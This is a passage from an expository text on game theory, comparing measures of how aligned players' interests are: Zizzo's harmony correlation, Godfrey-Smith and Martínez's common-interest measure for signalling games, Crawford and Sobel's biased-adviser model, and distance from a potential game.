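When R + P differs from T + S, greed and fear are unequal shares of the payoff range. If d is the difference between them, then

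r = (K² + d²/2 − 1)/(K² + d²/2 + 1)

In the example dilemma, K² is 0.16 and d²/2 is only 0.02. The formula also shows that r is negative in every symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed and fear are both positive and add up to 1 − K, so d² is less than (1 − K)². Therefore K² + d²/2 is less than K² + (1 − K)², which is less than 1 whenever K is between 0 and 1.

Within the Prisoner's Dilemma, r adds little to K. It ranks the eight games that Gächter and colleagues designed in the same order as K, except that it swaps the fifth and sixth. The sixth scores higher on r only because its fear is much larger than its greed, and that is not a good reason to call it more harmonious. The advantage of r is that it also applies to other games.

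### Experiments on harmony and cooperation

Zizzo and the economist Jonathan Tan tested whether people cooperate more in more harmonious games. They used some games with randomly drawn payoffs and some well-known ones, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, a coordination game, three versions of a trust game, and Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way. For each game they compared measures of harmony, including the Pearson and Spearman correlations, with the average rate of cooperation.

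Zizzo reports correlations of 0.557 to 0.962 between harmony and cooperation, depending on the set of games and on which outcome counted as cooperative. The correlation was above 0.8 for the well-known games and above 0.55 for the random ones. In another ten games with three choices for each player, eight of them random, it was between 0.579 and 0.627. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* (2002) reports that harmony explained two thirds or more of the variance in average cooperation in the well-known games.

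The definition of cooperation is a likely reason for the weaker results in random games. The cooperative choice is obvious in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a table of random payoffs. Zizzo discusses two candidates for the cooperative outcome, the cell with the highest sum of payoffs and the cell with the highest product, which can differ. In some random games, the choice that leads to the highest sum is also the best choice for a selfish player, so people make it whether or not the game is harmonious. A lack of variety in harmony is a less likely explanation. When the payoffs in a four-cell table are independent, r has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so random games range from strong conflict to close agreement.

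The high figures for the well-known games also deserve some caution. With seven games, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.97. Averaging over players also removes the differences between individuals, which were large in the experiments of Gächter and colleagues. Zizzo and Tan (2007), in *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 × 2 games*, combined data from Oxford and Frankfurt an der Oder. When they separated the data by experiment, country and what players had learned from earlier games, harmony and a related index of similarity together explained around half of the variance in average cooperation.

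A selfish player has reason to cooperate in a pure coordination game but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a set of games that includes both would produce a positive correlation between harmony and cooperation even if players paid no attention to harmony. Zizzo and Tan (2011), in *Game harmony*, regard it as a strength of the measure that it predicts cooperation without information about the players' rationality, beliefs or concern for others. But this also means that the measure cannot show which of these explains the cooperation.

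Zizzo offers two explanations in which harmony itself matters. In one, players think as a team when their interests seem close enough, and Zizzo assumes that this becomes more likely as harmony increases. In the other, players compare a new game with games they remember, and treat games with similar harmony as similar. Suppose a player remembers getting 1 by defecting in the example dilemma, and 6 by cooperating in a coordination game that pays each player the sum of the dilemma's payoffs. This player will cooperate in the dilemma if its similarity to the coordination game, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 1/6. If every payoff in the dilemma rises by 5, the remembered payoffs become 6 and 16, and the threshold rises to 3/8. Harmony stays the same, so in this explanation cooperation also depends on the level of the payoffs, which harmony doesn't measure.

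### A larger set of games

A much larger experiment gives some indication of which features of a payoff table affect people's choices. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people. They generated 1,208 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50 points and had people play them from both sides, for a total of 2,416 decision problems. Each person played 20 games, each with a different partner, and saw no results until the end. The set excludes games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

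Zhu and colleagues studied how reliably people choose what is best for themselves, rather than cooperation. They fitted a model in which players sometimes choose the worse option, and used a neural network to estimate how often this happens in each game. They then tried to explain the differences between games with 18 features of the payoff tables, using LASSO, a regression method that drops features which add little to the prediction.

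Two of the features concern alignment, and the method dropped both. One, called pure motives, records whether the players rank the outcomes in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order. It puts the two extremes of alignment in one class and everything else in another. The second, the distance from a zero-sum game, adds up the absolute changes in the players' total payoff over the four moves between neighbouring cells. It is 0 for matching pennies and 12 for the stag hunt, but 8 for both the example dilemma and pure coordination. It also doubles if all the payoffs double. Neither feature measures what r measures, so dropping them is not evidence for or against game harmony. The method can also drop a useful feature if others carry the same information.

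The method did keep a more informative feature, which is whether a game has an equilibrium that gives both players their highest payoff in the table. Choices were less noisy in games with such an equilibrium. When Zhu and colleagues predicted the choices directly with a small decision tree, this feature was the most important. The stag hunt has such an equilibrium, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma. Axelrod's measure takes this feature into account, but r does not.

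### What the stag hunt's score leaves out

The stag hunt has a correlation near zero even though both hunters prefer sharing the stag to every other outcome. One defense of this score is that r covers all the outcomes, including some the hunters disagree about. If only one hunts the stag, each would rather it were the other.

The correlation r can rank games in the wrong order for predicting cooperation. In one stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 9 if the partner hunts the stag and 6 if both hunt hares, and a failed stag hunt is worth 0. This game has a correlation of −0.33. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 has a correlation of −0.22, so it counts as more aligned. Yet two hunters who expect each other to hunt the stag have no reason to switch, while the players in the dilemma always have a reason to defect. The correlation does not reflect which cells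 a player can move between, and this determines whether an outcome is stable.

A single correlation also doesn't show which player's choice the conflict is over. In Borden's example, the woman's cleaning is good for both partners, while the man's cleaning is good for her and bad for him, so any conflict is over his choice. Kelley and Thibaut's separate effects show this, but r and the index that combines those effects do not.

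### Which outcomes should count

The value of r depends on how finely the table divides the players' choices. If the example dilemma lists defection as two equivalent actions for each player, r changes from −0.69 to −0.62. The stag hunt is more sensitive: its correlation falls from −0.03 to −0.29 if there are two equivalent ways of hunting hares, and rises to 0.18 if there are two equivalent ways of hunting the stag.

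Zizzo acknowledges this limitation and proposes merging equivalent choices before calculating r. This solves the problem for exact duplicates, but if one way of hunting hares pays slightly more than the other, they are not equivalent and both remain in the table. A tiny change in one payoff can therefore change the score substantially.

A related objection is that the correlation gives outcomes nobody would choose as much weight as any others. Suppose each driver in the pure coordination game can also stay at home and give the other a present, which lowers the giver's payoff by 10 and raises the receiver's by 10. If both do this, the presents cancel out. Staying at home is worse than driving whatever the other driver does, so neither will choose it. They still only have to agree on a side of the road, but the correlation drops from 1 to −0.99.

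One remedy is to count only outcomes that the players might reach. Zizzo rejects a version that uses only equilibrium payoffs, because the measure would then depend on having the right theory of equilibrium for each game. It would also miss the conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players get the same payoff in the only equilibrium. A milder remedy is to remove any choice that is always worse than another. This restores the drivers' score to 1, but it also misses the conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it removes cooperation and leaves a single outcome, for which r is undefined.

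One could also reply that people's preferences do not depend on what they end up doing, so a measure of how far preferences differ should not depend on how the players will behave. The two drivers would disagree about who should give the other a present even if the matter never came up. But this does not justify giving every cell the same weight. If the table lists two ways of hunting hares instead of one, the equally weighted correlation can change even though the hunters' preferences are the same.

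*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) defines alignment as the correlation between two agents' objectives under a stated probability distribution over the relevant situations, so anyone who reports a value has to say which distribution they used. If all cells have equal weight, this is Zizzo's measure. The next table shows how other weights change the correlation in two of the example games when each player independently cooperates, or hunts the stag, with a given probability.

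| Probability of cooperating or hunting the stag | r in the Prisoner's Dilemma | r in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| 33% | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| 67% | −0.77 | 0.18 |
| 90% | −0.88 | 0.40 |

In the stag hunt, the values for 33 and 67 per cent match those from duplicating the hare and the stag, because listing a choice twice has the same effect as doubling its weight. Stating the weights removes this problem, since one can then divide a choice's probability among its duplicates.

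The sign of the stag hunt's correlation depends on the weights. It is positive if both hunters usually go for the stag, because the most common departure is that one hunts a hare instead, which makes both worse off. It is negative if they usually hunt hares, because a hunter who tries for the stag alone loses 2 and the other gains 1. In the dilemma, r is negative throughout and lowest when the players cooperate most, because defecting against a cooperator then accounts for most of the variation in their payoffs.

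Stating the weights lets readers see which ones were chosen, but it does not establish which weights are right. Farzulla describes how the choice of weights can affect experiments with learning agents that share resources. Two agents with opposed targets may have rewards that are not negatively correlated across the situations that can arise. In a companion study, changing the range of targets changed the conclusions about agents with opposed objectives.

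## Shared preferences between a sender and a receiver of signals

The correlation between two players' payoffs depends on the weight each outcome gets, and a payoff table doesn't include these weights. A signalling game provides some of them, because the world is in one of several states, each with a known probability. The sender sees the state and sends a signal to the receiver, who has to act without seeing the state. If their preferences differ, the sender may have a reason to mislead the receiver, so a measure of alignment should help to predict how much the receiver can learn from the signal.

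### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969, and *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes its standard form. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine both players' payoffs. In the version here, the signal doesn't directly affect payoffs, which economists call cheap talk. Signals have no meaning in advance, and they carry information only if the sender uses them more often in some states than in others.

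Lewis's players choose their strategies rationally. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so that strategies with high payoffs become more common. Both versions always have an equilibrium without communication, known as babbling. If the signals have nothing to do with the state, the receiver may as well ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative.

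Two of the four example games have close counterparts in signaling. Suppose the sender sees the result of a coin toss and the receiver has to guess it. If both win when the guess is right, the game resembles pure coordination, and the sender can signal red for heads and blue for tails so that the receiver always guesses right. If the sender instead wins when the guess is wrong, the game resembles matching pennies, and the receiver has no reason to trust the signal.

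The Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt have no such counterpart, because neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. Talk can still help hunters who have private information about themselves. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017), each villager has a private cost of hunting, between 0 and slightly more than 1, and gains 1 only if everyone hunts. Without talk, nobody hunts in equilibrium. If the villagers first announce whether their costs are at most 1, and hunt only if everyone says yes, the hunt takes place whenever it is worthwhile for all of them.

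### Counting disagreements

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, proposed a measure of shared preferences, C, for signalling games. In each state, the sender and the receiver each rank the acts that the receiver could choose. One counts the pairs of acts that they rank in opposite order, and then averages over the states, weighting each by its probability. If the average is τ and there are n acts, and therefore n(n − 1)/2 pairs, then

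C = 1 − 2τ / n(n − 1)

C is 1 if the two rankings are the same in every state and 0 if they are reversed in every state. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) illustrates C with three equally likely states. Each cell lists the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Act 2** | 6, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 6 |
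| **Act 3** | 0, 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 3 |

In state 1, the sender prefers act 2, then act 1, then act 3, while the receiver prefers act 3, then act 2, then act 1. They agree that act 2 is better than act 1 and disagree about the other two pairs. In state 2 they agree about all three pairs, and in state 3 they disagree about two. The average number of disagreements per state is 4/3, so C = 1 − (4/3)/3 = 5/9.

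C depends only on the order of the payoffs within each state, so changing the units of either player's payoffs doesn't affect it. It doesn't use comparisons between states, which is sensible because neither player chooses the state. The correlation r does use them, and its value over the nine cells is −0.04.

However, C treats a disagreement over a trivial difference in payoff the same as one over a huge difference. It also depends on how finely we describe the acts, so listing act 2 twice in the table raises C from 5/9 to 2/3. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found that a measure giving extra weight to agreement about the best act predicted communication less well.

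### Communication in random games

With three equally likely states and three acts, C has ten possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/9. For each value, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games with random whole-number payoffs from 0 to 99. They then searched by computer for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. This information is 0 bits if the acts are unrelated to the state, and log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, if each state always leads to a different act. Measuring acts rather than signals excludes cases in which the signals carry information but the receiver ignores them.

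The proportion of games with an informative equilibrium rose with each step in C. The true proportions may be higher, because the search can miss equilibria. The largest amount of information at any equilibrium also rose with C, though less smoothly. It was already substantial at the lowest values of C, and some games with high C had equilibria that conveyed only 0.03 bits.

Players may not reach an informative equilibrium even when one exists. In their second study, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith therefore simulated the evolution of a population of senders and a population of receivers. Each sender type assigned one of three signals to each of three states, and each receiver type assigned one of three acts to each signal, so each population could contain 27 types. Types that earned more than their population's average became more common. The study again used 1,500 random games for each value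 of C and ran each game from 1,000 random starting points, for a total of 15 million runs. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith counted a run as communication if, after 1,000 units of time, the acts carried more than 0.001 bits of information about the state.

The share of runs with communication also rose with each step in C. The correlation between the ten shares and the ten proportions from the first study was 0.9990. So on average, communication evolves more often at levels of C where more games have an informative equilibrium. But two series that both rise steadily with C will have a high correlation even if they match only roughly, and comparing averages doesn't show how well C predicts the result in a particular game.

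### When nobody needs the information

In 165 of the 1,500 games with C = 1, no run led to communication. These were exactly the games in which the same act was best in every state, so the receiver could choose it without using the signal. About as many such games would be expected by chance. If each of the three acts is equally likely to be best in any state, the same act is best in all three states in one game out of nine, or about 167 out of 1,500.

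Godfrey-Smith and Martínez use contingency of payoff, or K, to measure how much a player's ranking of acts depends on the state. They compare the player's rankings in each pair of states and average the results. K is 0 if the player ranks the acts the same way in every state, and it increases as acts that are good in one state become bad in others. A low K for the receiver generally makes communication rare, because one act does well enough in every state.

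A sender with a low K wants much the same act in every state. If C is high, the receiver wants that act too and doesn't need a signal. If C is intermediate, the receiver's preferences must vary more with the state, and the two can reach a compromise in which the receiver gets some information. In these games, communication was more common at intermediate values of C than at higher or lower values. More agreement can therefore mean less communication, and we can't tell from a single measure of shared preferences when this will happen.

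### Informative signals between opponents

A few games have an informative equilibrium even though C is 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple one, again with three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Act 2** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| **Act 3** | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

Suppose the sender sends signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1. It responds to signal 2 by choosing act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

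After signal 1, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2. A receiver who was sure of state 1 would choose act 3, which gives the receiver 6 and the sender 0. But act 3 gives the receiver nothing in state 2, so its average payoff is 4, compared with 4.67 for act 1. The signal's ambiguity therefore leads the receiver to choose act 1, a compromise that is second best for both players. After signal 2, all three acts give the receiver an average of 2, so the receiver has no reason to stop mixing.

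The sender also has no reason to change. In state 1, signal 1 yields 5 and signal 2 yields an average of 4. In the other two states, both signals yield 2. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state.

This equilibrium is fragile because the receiver could also respond to signal 2 with act 1 without lowering its own payoff, and the acts would then carry no information. The communication also benefits neither agent. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, which is what they would get if the receiver ignored the signals and always chose act 1.

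These players are arguably not completely opposed, since in state 1 they share a second-best outcome that is almost as good as their best. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore refined C by adding an imaginary act in each state that gives each player their average payoff in that state. In state 1, both players prefer act 1 to this average. With the imaginary acts included, the players agree about one comparison out of 18, so the refined measure is above 0. But even the refined measure is 0 in some games with an informative equilibrium.

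In a constant-sum game, communication at equilibrium gives both players the same average payoffs they would get without it. This is because the receiver can always get at least the payoff of ignoring the signals, and the sender can prevent the receiver from getting more by sending signals at random.

Signals can also remain informative when the players never reach an equilibrium. In the coin-guessing game where the sender wins if the guess is wrong, suppose the receiver guesses heads on seeing red. The sender then starts to show red for tails. When the receiver notices and guesses tails on red, the sender goes back to showing red for heads. The colour always identifies the side of the coin, and the receiver always acts on it, but each player is only exploiting the other's last move.

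Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found similar cycles in their simulations. In one game with C = 0, senders mostly sent signal 1 in state 3, and some also sent it in state 2. When few sent it in state 2, signal 1 was a good sign of state 3, where act 2 was best for receivers. As more receivers responded with act 2, senders gained by sending signal 1 in state 2, where act 2 gave them 99. But once signal 1 often meant state 2, receivers switched to act 1, which in state 2 gave them 95 and senders nothing. Senders then stopped using signal 1 in state 2, and the cycle began again. The information stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. Some cooperation was also stable during the cycle, because senders never used signal 1 in state 1 and receivers could rely on this.

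Such cases are rare, but their exact frequency is unclear. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith report ten thousand out of half a million runs, or 2 per cent, but their design implies 1.5 million runs at C = 0. If the ten thousand is correct and all 1.5 million runs took place, the rate is about 0.7 per cent. None of the runs approached an informative equilibrium. When the simulations gave each type a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating into another, communication at C = 0 disappeared, although communication still increased with C.

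### The same information can serve either player

C is also a poor guide to which player benefits from communication. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* analyses a game of Skyrms's with three equally likely states. In state 3, both players want act 2, which gives each of them 10. In the other two states, the sender wants act 3, which gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8. The receiver prefers act 1 in state 1 and act 2 in state 2, each of which gives the receiver 10 and the sender 2. The players disagree about two of the nine comparisons, so C is 7/9.

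In one equilibrium, the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with act 3. The sender always gets 10 and the receiver averages 8.67. In another, the sender uses one signal for state 1 and a different one for states 2 and 3, and the receiver responds with act 1 or act 2. The receiver always gets 10 and the sender averages 4.67. The signals convey 0.92 bits in both equilibria.

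Skyrms counts the first equilibrium as deceptive because its ambiguous signal makes a false state seem more likely and the sender benefits. Martínez replies that some of the fairest compromises between the two players would also be deceptive by this definition. He instead proposes scoring each player separately, based on how far the acts fall short of what that player wants. These scores can distinguish the two equilibria, which C and the amount of information cannot do.

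### A sender with a constant bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the best-known model of communication between players with different preferences. In this model, the state is a point on a line, and misalignment is the distance between the actions that the sender and the receiver consider best. The model is also a starting point for research on whether to delegate a decision to a biased expert.

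Suppose a client has to choose how much to invest, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adviser knows the amount x that is best for the client, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, but wants the client to invest x + b. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the actual investment and the one they prefer. The bias b is the distance between their preferred investments, so rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't affect it.

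Exact honesty cannot be an equilibrium if b is above 0, because the adviser would add b to every number if the client believed them all. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser can at most reveal which of several intervals contains x.

1. If the client knows only that x lies between two boundaries, the best investment is the midpoint.
2. At a boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so the adviser's preferred investment must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, this means that t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4, and therefore that t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.
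3. If the first interval has length L, the lengths of N intervals add up to NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or NL + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1, and L must be positive, so 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With two messages the condition is 4b < 1, so the adviser can't communicate anything useful once b reaches 1/4. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through the case b = 0.1 in *Noisy talk*, where two messages are possible but three are not. The adviser sends the low message below 0.3 and the high one above it, and the client invests 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants an investment of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The client's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the adviser says nothing useful.

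| Bias b | Largest number of messages | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

The intervals are shortest at the low end because the adviser is tempted to exaggerate upwards. When the adviser recommends a low investment, the message goes against that bias, so it can be more precise.

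If we pick a state and two investments at random, the adviser and the client disagree about which investment is better with probability b − 2b³/3, as long as the bias b is at most 1/2. At b = 1/4, where communication ends, they still agree about 76 per cent of such pairs, so their common interest is quite high by the same method of counting as C. In C's random games the disagreements are scattered, so the players often agree about some states and can communicate about those. Crawford and Sobel's adviser always disagrees in the same direction and always has the same reason to exaggerate.

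The limit of 1/4 also holds only if the channel is perfect. Blume and colleagues assume that the client sometimes receives a random message instead of the one the adviser sent, and cannot tell the difference. The client then responds to low messages with somewhat higher investments, in case they are errors, which brings the response closer to what the adviser wants. With enough noise, some communication is possible for any b below 1/2.

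### Communication outside equilibrium

Crawford and Sobel's bound holds for agents in equilibrium, but not for agents that are still adapting to each other, although *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as a hard limit for learning agents that no architecture can exceed. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that learns by trial and error which messages give it the highest payoff, while the receiver knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. If the sender has a bias, its strategy never settles. In simulations, the sender typically used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it revealed the state almost exactly, but it kept shifting its messages upwards and the receiver kept adjusting. Over these cycles, both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium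 of the original model.

Large language models also reveal more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender and told them the state, the bias and the payoff rule. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, the information in their messages fell from 0.96 at a bias of b = 0.01 to 0.82 at b = 0.12, excluding one model that often broke the required format. The most informative equilibria would give 0.53 and 0.18. The models usually reported the state plus their bias, so the receiver, a statistical program fitted to their messages, could subtract the bias to recover the state.

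Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that this is not evidence that the models are honest against their own interests. When the receiver has already learned to interpret the messages, the sender's average loss is b² under full revelation and larger if it reports only the equilibrium intervals. Laboratory experiments with people have likewise found that communication declines as preferences diverge, but senders often reveal more than the theory predicts.

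## Distance from a potential game

Some of the learning agents in the last section never settled, because each adjustment by one player gave the other a reason to adjust. Players in a potential game cannot cycle like this if they improve their payoffs one at a time. To predict whether players will settle, researchers have therefore measured a game's distance from the nearest potential game. This distance may also seem a good measure of alignment, because in a potential game a single function gives every player's gain or loss from changing strategy.

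### Potential games

A game is an exact potential game if we can give each outcome a number, called its potential, such that whenever one player alone changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the example dilemma, let mutual cooperation have a potential of 0. If one player switches to defection, their payoff rises from 3 to 5, so the potential must rise to 2. If the other player then defects too, their own payoff rises from 0 to 1, so mutual defection has a potential of 3.

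| Game (first choice, second choice) | Both first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pure coordination (left, right) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | none | none | none | none |

This construction works only if every route to an outcome gives the same number. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, whose 1996 paper made potential games a subject of study, turned this requirement into a test. Two choices for one player and two for another give four outcomes. The test is to go round these outcomes by changing one choice at a time, adding up the change in the mover's payoff at each step. The game has a potential if and only if the sum is zero for every such loop.

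In the dilemma, the row player gains 2 by defecting, and the column player then gains 1 by defecting too. The row player then loses 1 by returning to cooperation, and the column player loses 2 by doing the same, so the payoff changes sum to 0. In matching pennies, if both players start with heads, the column player gains 2 by switching to tails, and the row player then gains 2 by switching to tails as well. Each gains another 2 by switching back to heads in the same order. The changes sum to 8, so the game has no potential.

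In any symmetric two-by-two game, the payoff changes from the column player's moves cancel those from the row player's, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Every such game is therefore a potential game.

A potential game has the same equilibria as a game in which every player's payoff is the potential. The outcome with the highest potential is an equilibrium, so at least one pure equilibrium exists. If players take turns to improve their payoffs, the potential rises with each move until nobody can improve. Many learning rules also converge in these games. Congestion games are potential games, and an example is drivers choosing between roads whose delays depend on how many others use them. Some models of human oversight of AI systems also assume a potential game.

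A high potential does not mean that an outcome is good for the players. In the stag hunt, the outcome where both hunt hares has a higher potential than the one where both hunt the stag, although both hunters prefer the stag outcome. The potential is higher there because a hunter who switches alone loses 2 when both are hunting hares and only 1 when both are hunting the stag.

### Potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts

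Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, showed that every finite game is the sum of three parts.

The nonstrategic part gives each player an amount that depends only on what the others do. We find it by averaging a player's payoffs over that player's own choices, separately for each combination of the others' choices. No player can change their own amount by choosing differently, so it has no effect on the equilibria.

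Candogan and colleagues separate the other two parts by treating the game as a network. Each outcome is a point, a line joins any two outcomes that differ in one player's choice, and that player's gain from the change is a flow along the line. The potential part comes from the potential whose differences between outcomes best fit these gains by least squares. The remaining flow is the harmonic part. The amount flowing into each outcome equals the amount flowing out, so this part consists entirely of cycles.

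In a harmonic game, which has no potential part, every player choosing all options with equal probability is always an equilibrium. Almost no harmonic game has a pure equilibrium. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both harmonic.

A two-by-two game has only one cycle, so the calculation is short. Suppose we multiply the payoffs of pure coordination by 3 and add those of matching pennies.

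| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 4, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 4, 2 |

1. Starting from both heads, the column player loses 1 by switching to tails and the row player then gains 5 by switching too. The column player loses 1 by going back to heads, and the row player gains 5 by following. The sum is 8.
2. The harmonic part spreads this sum evenly over the four moves, so it contributes a gain of 2 to each.
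3. Subtracting 2 from each gain leaves −3, 3, −3 and 3. These fit a potential of 3 when the coins match and 0 when they don't.
4. The nonstrategic part is 1.5 for each player in every cell. Adding it back gives the nearest potential game, in which both players get 3 if the coins match and 0 otherwise.

To measure the distance between two games, Candogan and colleagues square the difference between each pair of corresponding payoffs, multiply each square by the number of choices open to the player who receives that payoff, add the results and take the square root. Here all eight payoffs differ by 1 and each player has two choices, so the distance is √(8 × 2) = 4. Matching pennies is also 4 away from the nearest potential game, because adding a coordination game doesn't change the harmonic part.

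The distance limits how misleading the nearest potential game can be. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Candogan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the nearest potential game is an ε-equilibrium of the original game, with

ε ≤ 2d/√h

where d is the distance and h is the number of choices of the player who has the fewest. In the mixture this gives about 5.7, which is useless because no single move in the game gains more than 5. The formula has to cover games of every size, and in a two-by-two game one can do better. The gain from each move differs between the two games by exactly d/2, so ε is at most 2.

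If we add the payoffs of pure coordination once instead of three times, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 0 when the coins match, and they get −1 and 1 when the coins don't. The nearest potential game is then pure coordination, in which both showing heads is an equilibrium. In the mixture, the column player would gain 1 by switching to tails. That gain is within the limit of 2, but the mixture has no pure equilibrium.

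### Conflict in the nonstrategic part

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exact potential game, so its distance is 0, the same as for pure coordination. The row player's payoffs can be split into a potential function shared by both players and a term that depends only on the column player's action. The distance ignores the second term because it doesn't affect how much the row player gains by switching actions. The column player's payoffs split the same way.

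| Row player's choice, column player's choice | Payoff | Nonstrategic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the nonstrategic part, a player loses 3.5 when the other defects. This loss is the harm that makes the game a dilemma. It is also the average effect of the other player's choice, which Kelley and Thibaut called fate control. The method of Candogan and colleagues removes the nonstrategic part before calculating any distance. In what remains, both players prefer to defect, and these preferences are fully compatible.

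Suppose both players receive the dilemma's potential as their payoff, which is 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Each still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. But the players now want the same outcomes, and mutual defection is best for both. The two games differ only in their nonstrategic parts. Both have a distance of 0, although the correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.69 in the dilemma and 1 in the new game.

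Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the nonstrategic part can turn any game with a pure equilibrium into one whose pure equilibria are exactly its Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning those where no player can do better without another doing worse. Whether equilibria are good for the players can therefore depend entirely on the nonstrategic part, which the distance ignores.

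Even complete opposition can be at distance 0. Candogan and colleagues give this example:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Second** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player who makes the first choice gains 1 and the other player loses 1, whatever the other player chooses. The game is zero-sum, but it has a potential, which is the number of players who make the first choice. Both players will make that choice, and neither will then have a reason to switch.

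The distance measures how far the players' incentives to change actions are from fitting a single potential function, not whether the players want the same outcomes. In a two-by-two game, it is the difference between the two players' values for what Kelley and Thibaut call the effect of matching. These values are opposite in matching pennies and equal in the prisoner's dilemma, so the distance is zero in the dilemma. The distance does not include the effect of the other player's choice, which accounts for most of the dilemma's conflict.

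### A team game and a zero-sum game

A simpler split keeps this conflict in view. If A and B are the two players' payoffs in a cell, then each player's payoff is the sum of a part they share and a part on which they are opposed:

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2
B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

The first part is a common-payoff game, also called a team game, and the second is a zero-sum game. In the dilemma, the team payoff is 3 when both players cooperate, 2.5 when only one defects, and 1 when both defect. The row player's payoff in the zero-sum game is 0 when both make the same choice, −2.5 when only the column player defects, and 2.5 when only the row player does.

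One can measure alignment by comparing how much each part of this split varies across the cells. In the dilemma, the squared deviations from the average add up to 2.25 in the team game and 12.5 in the zero-sum game, so conflict accounts for 85 per cent of the variation. The difference between these two sums, divided by their total, is Kelley and Thibaut's index of correspondence, so the measure, like the index, depends on the units of each player's payoffs.

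Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the split to determine what two players should get if they can sign a binding agreement and pay each other. Their answer, the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value, adds the best payoff in the team game to what each player can secure in the zero-sum game.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they go to the same place, they share its customers equally. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1.

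| First vendor, second vendor | Earnings | Team game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

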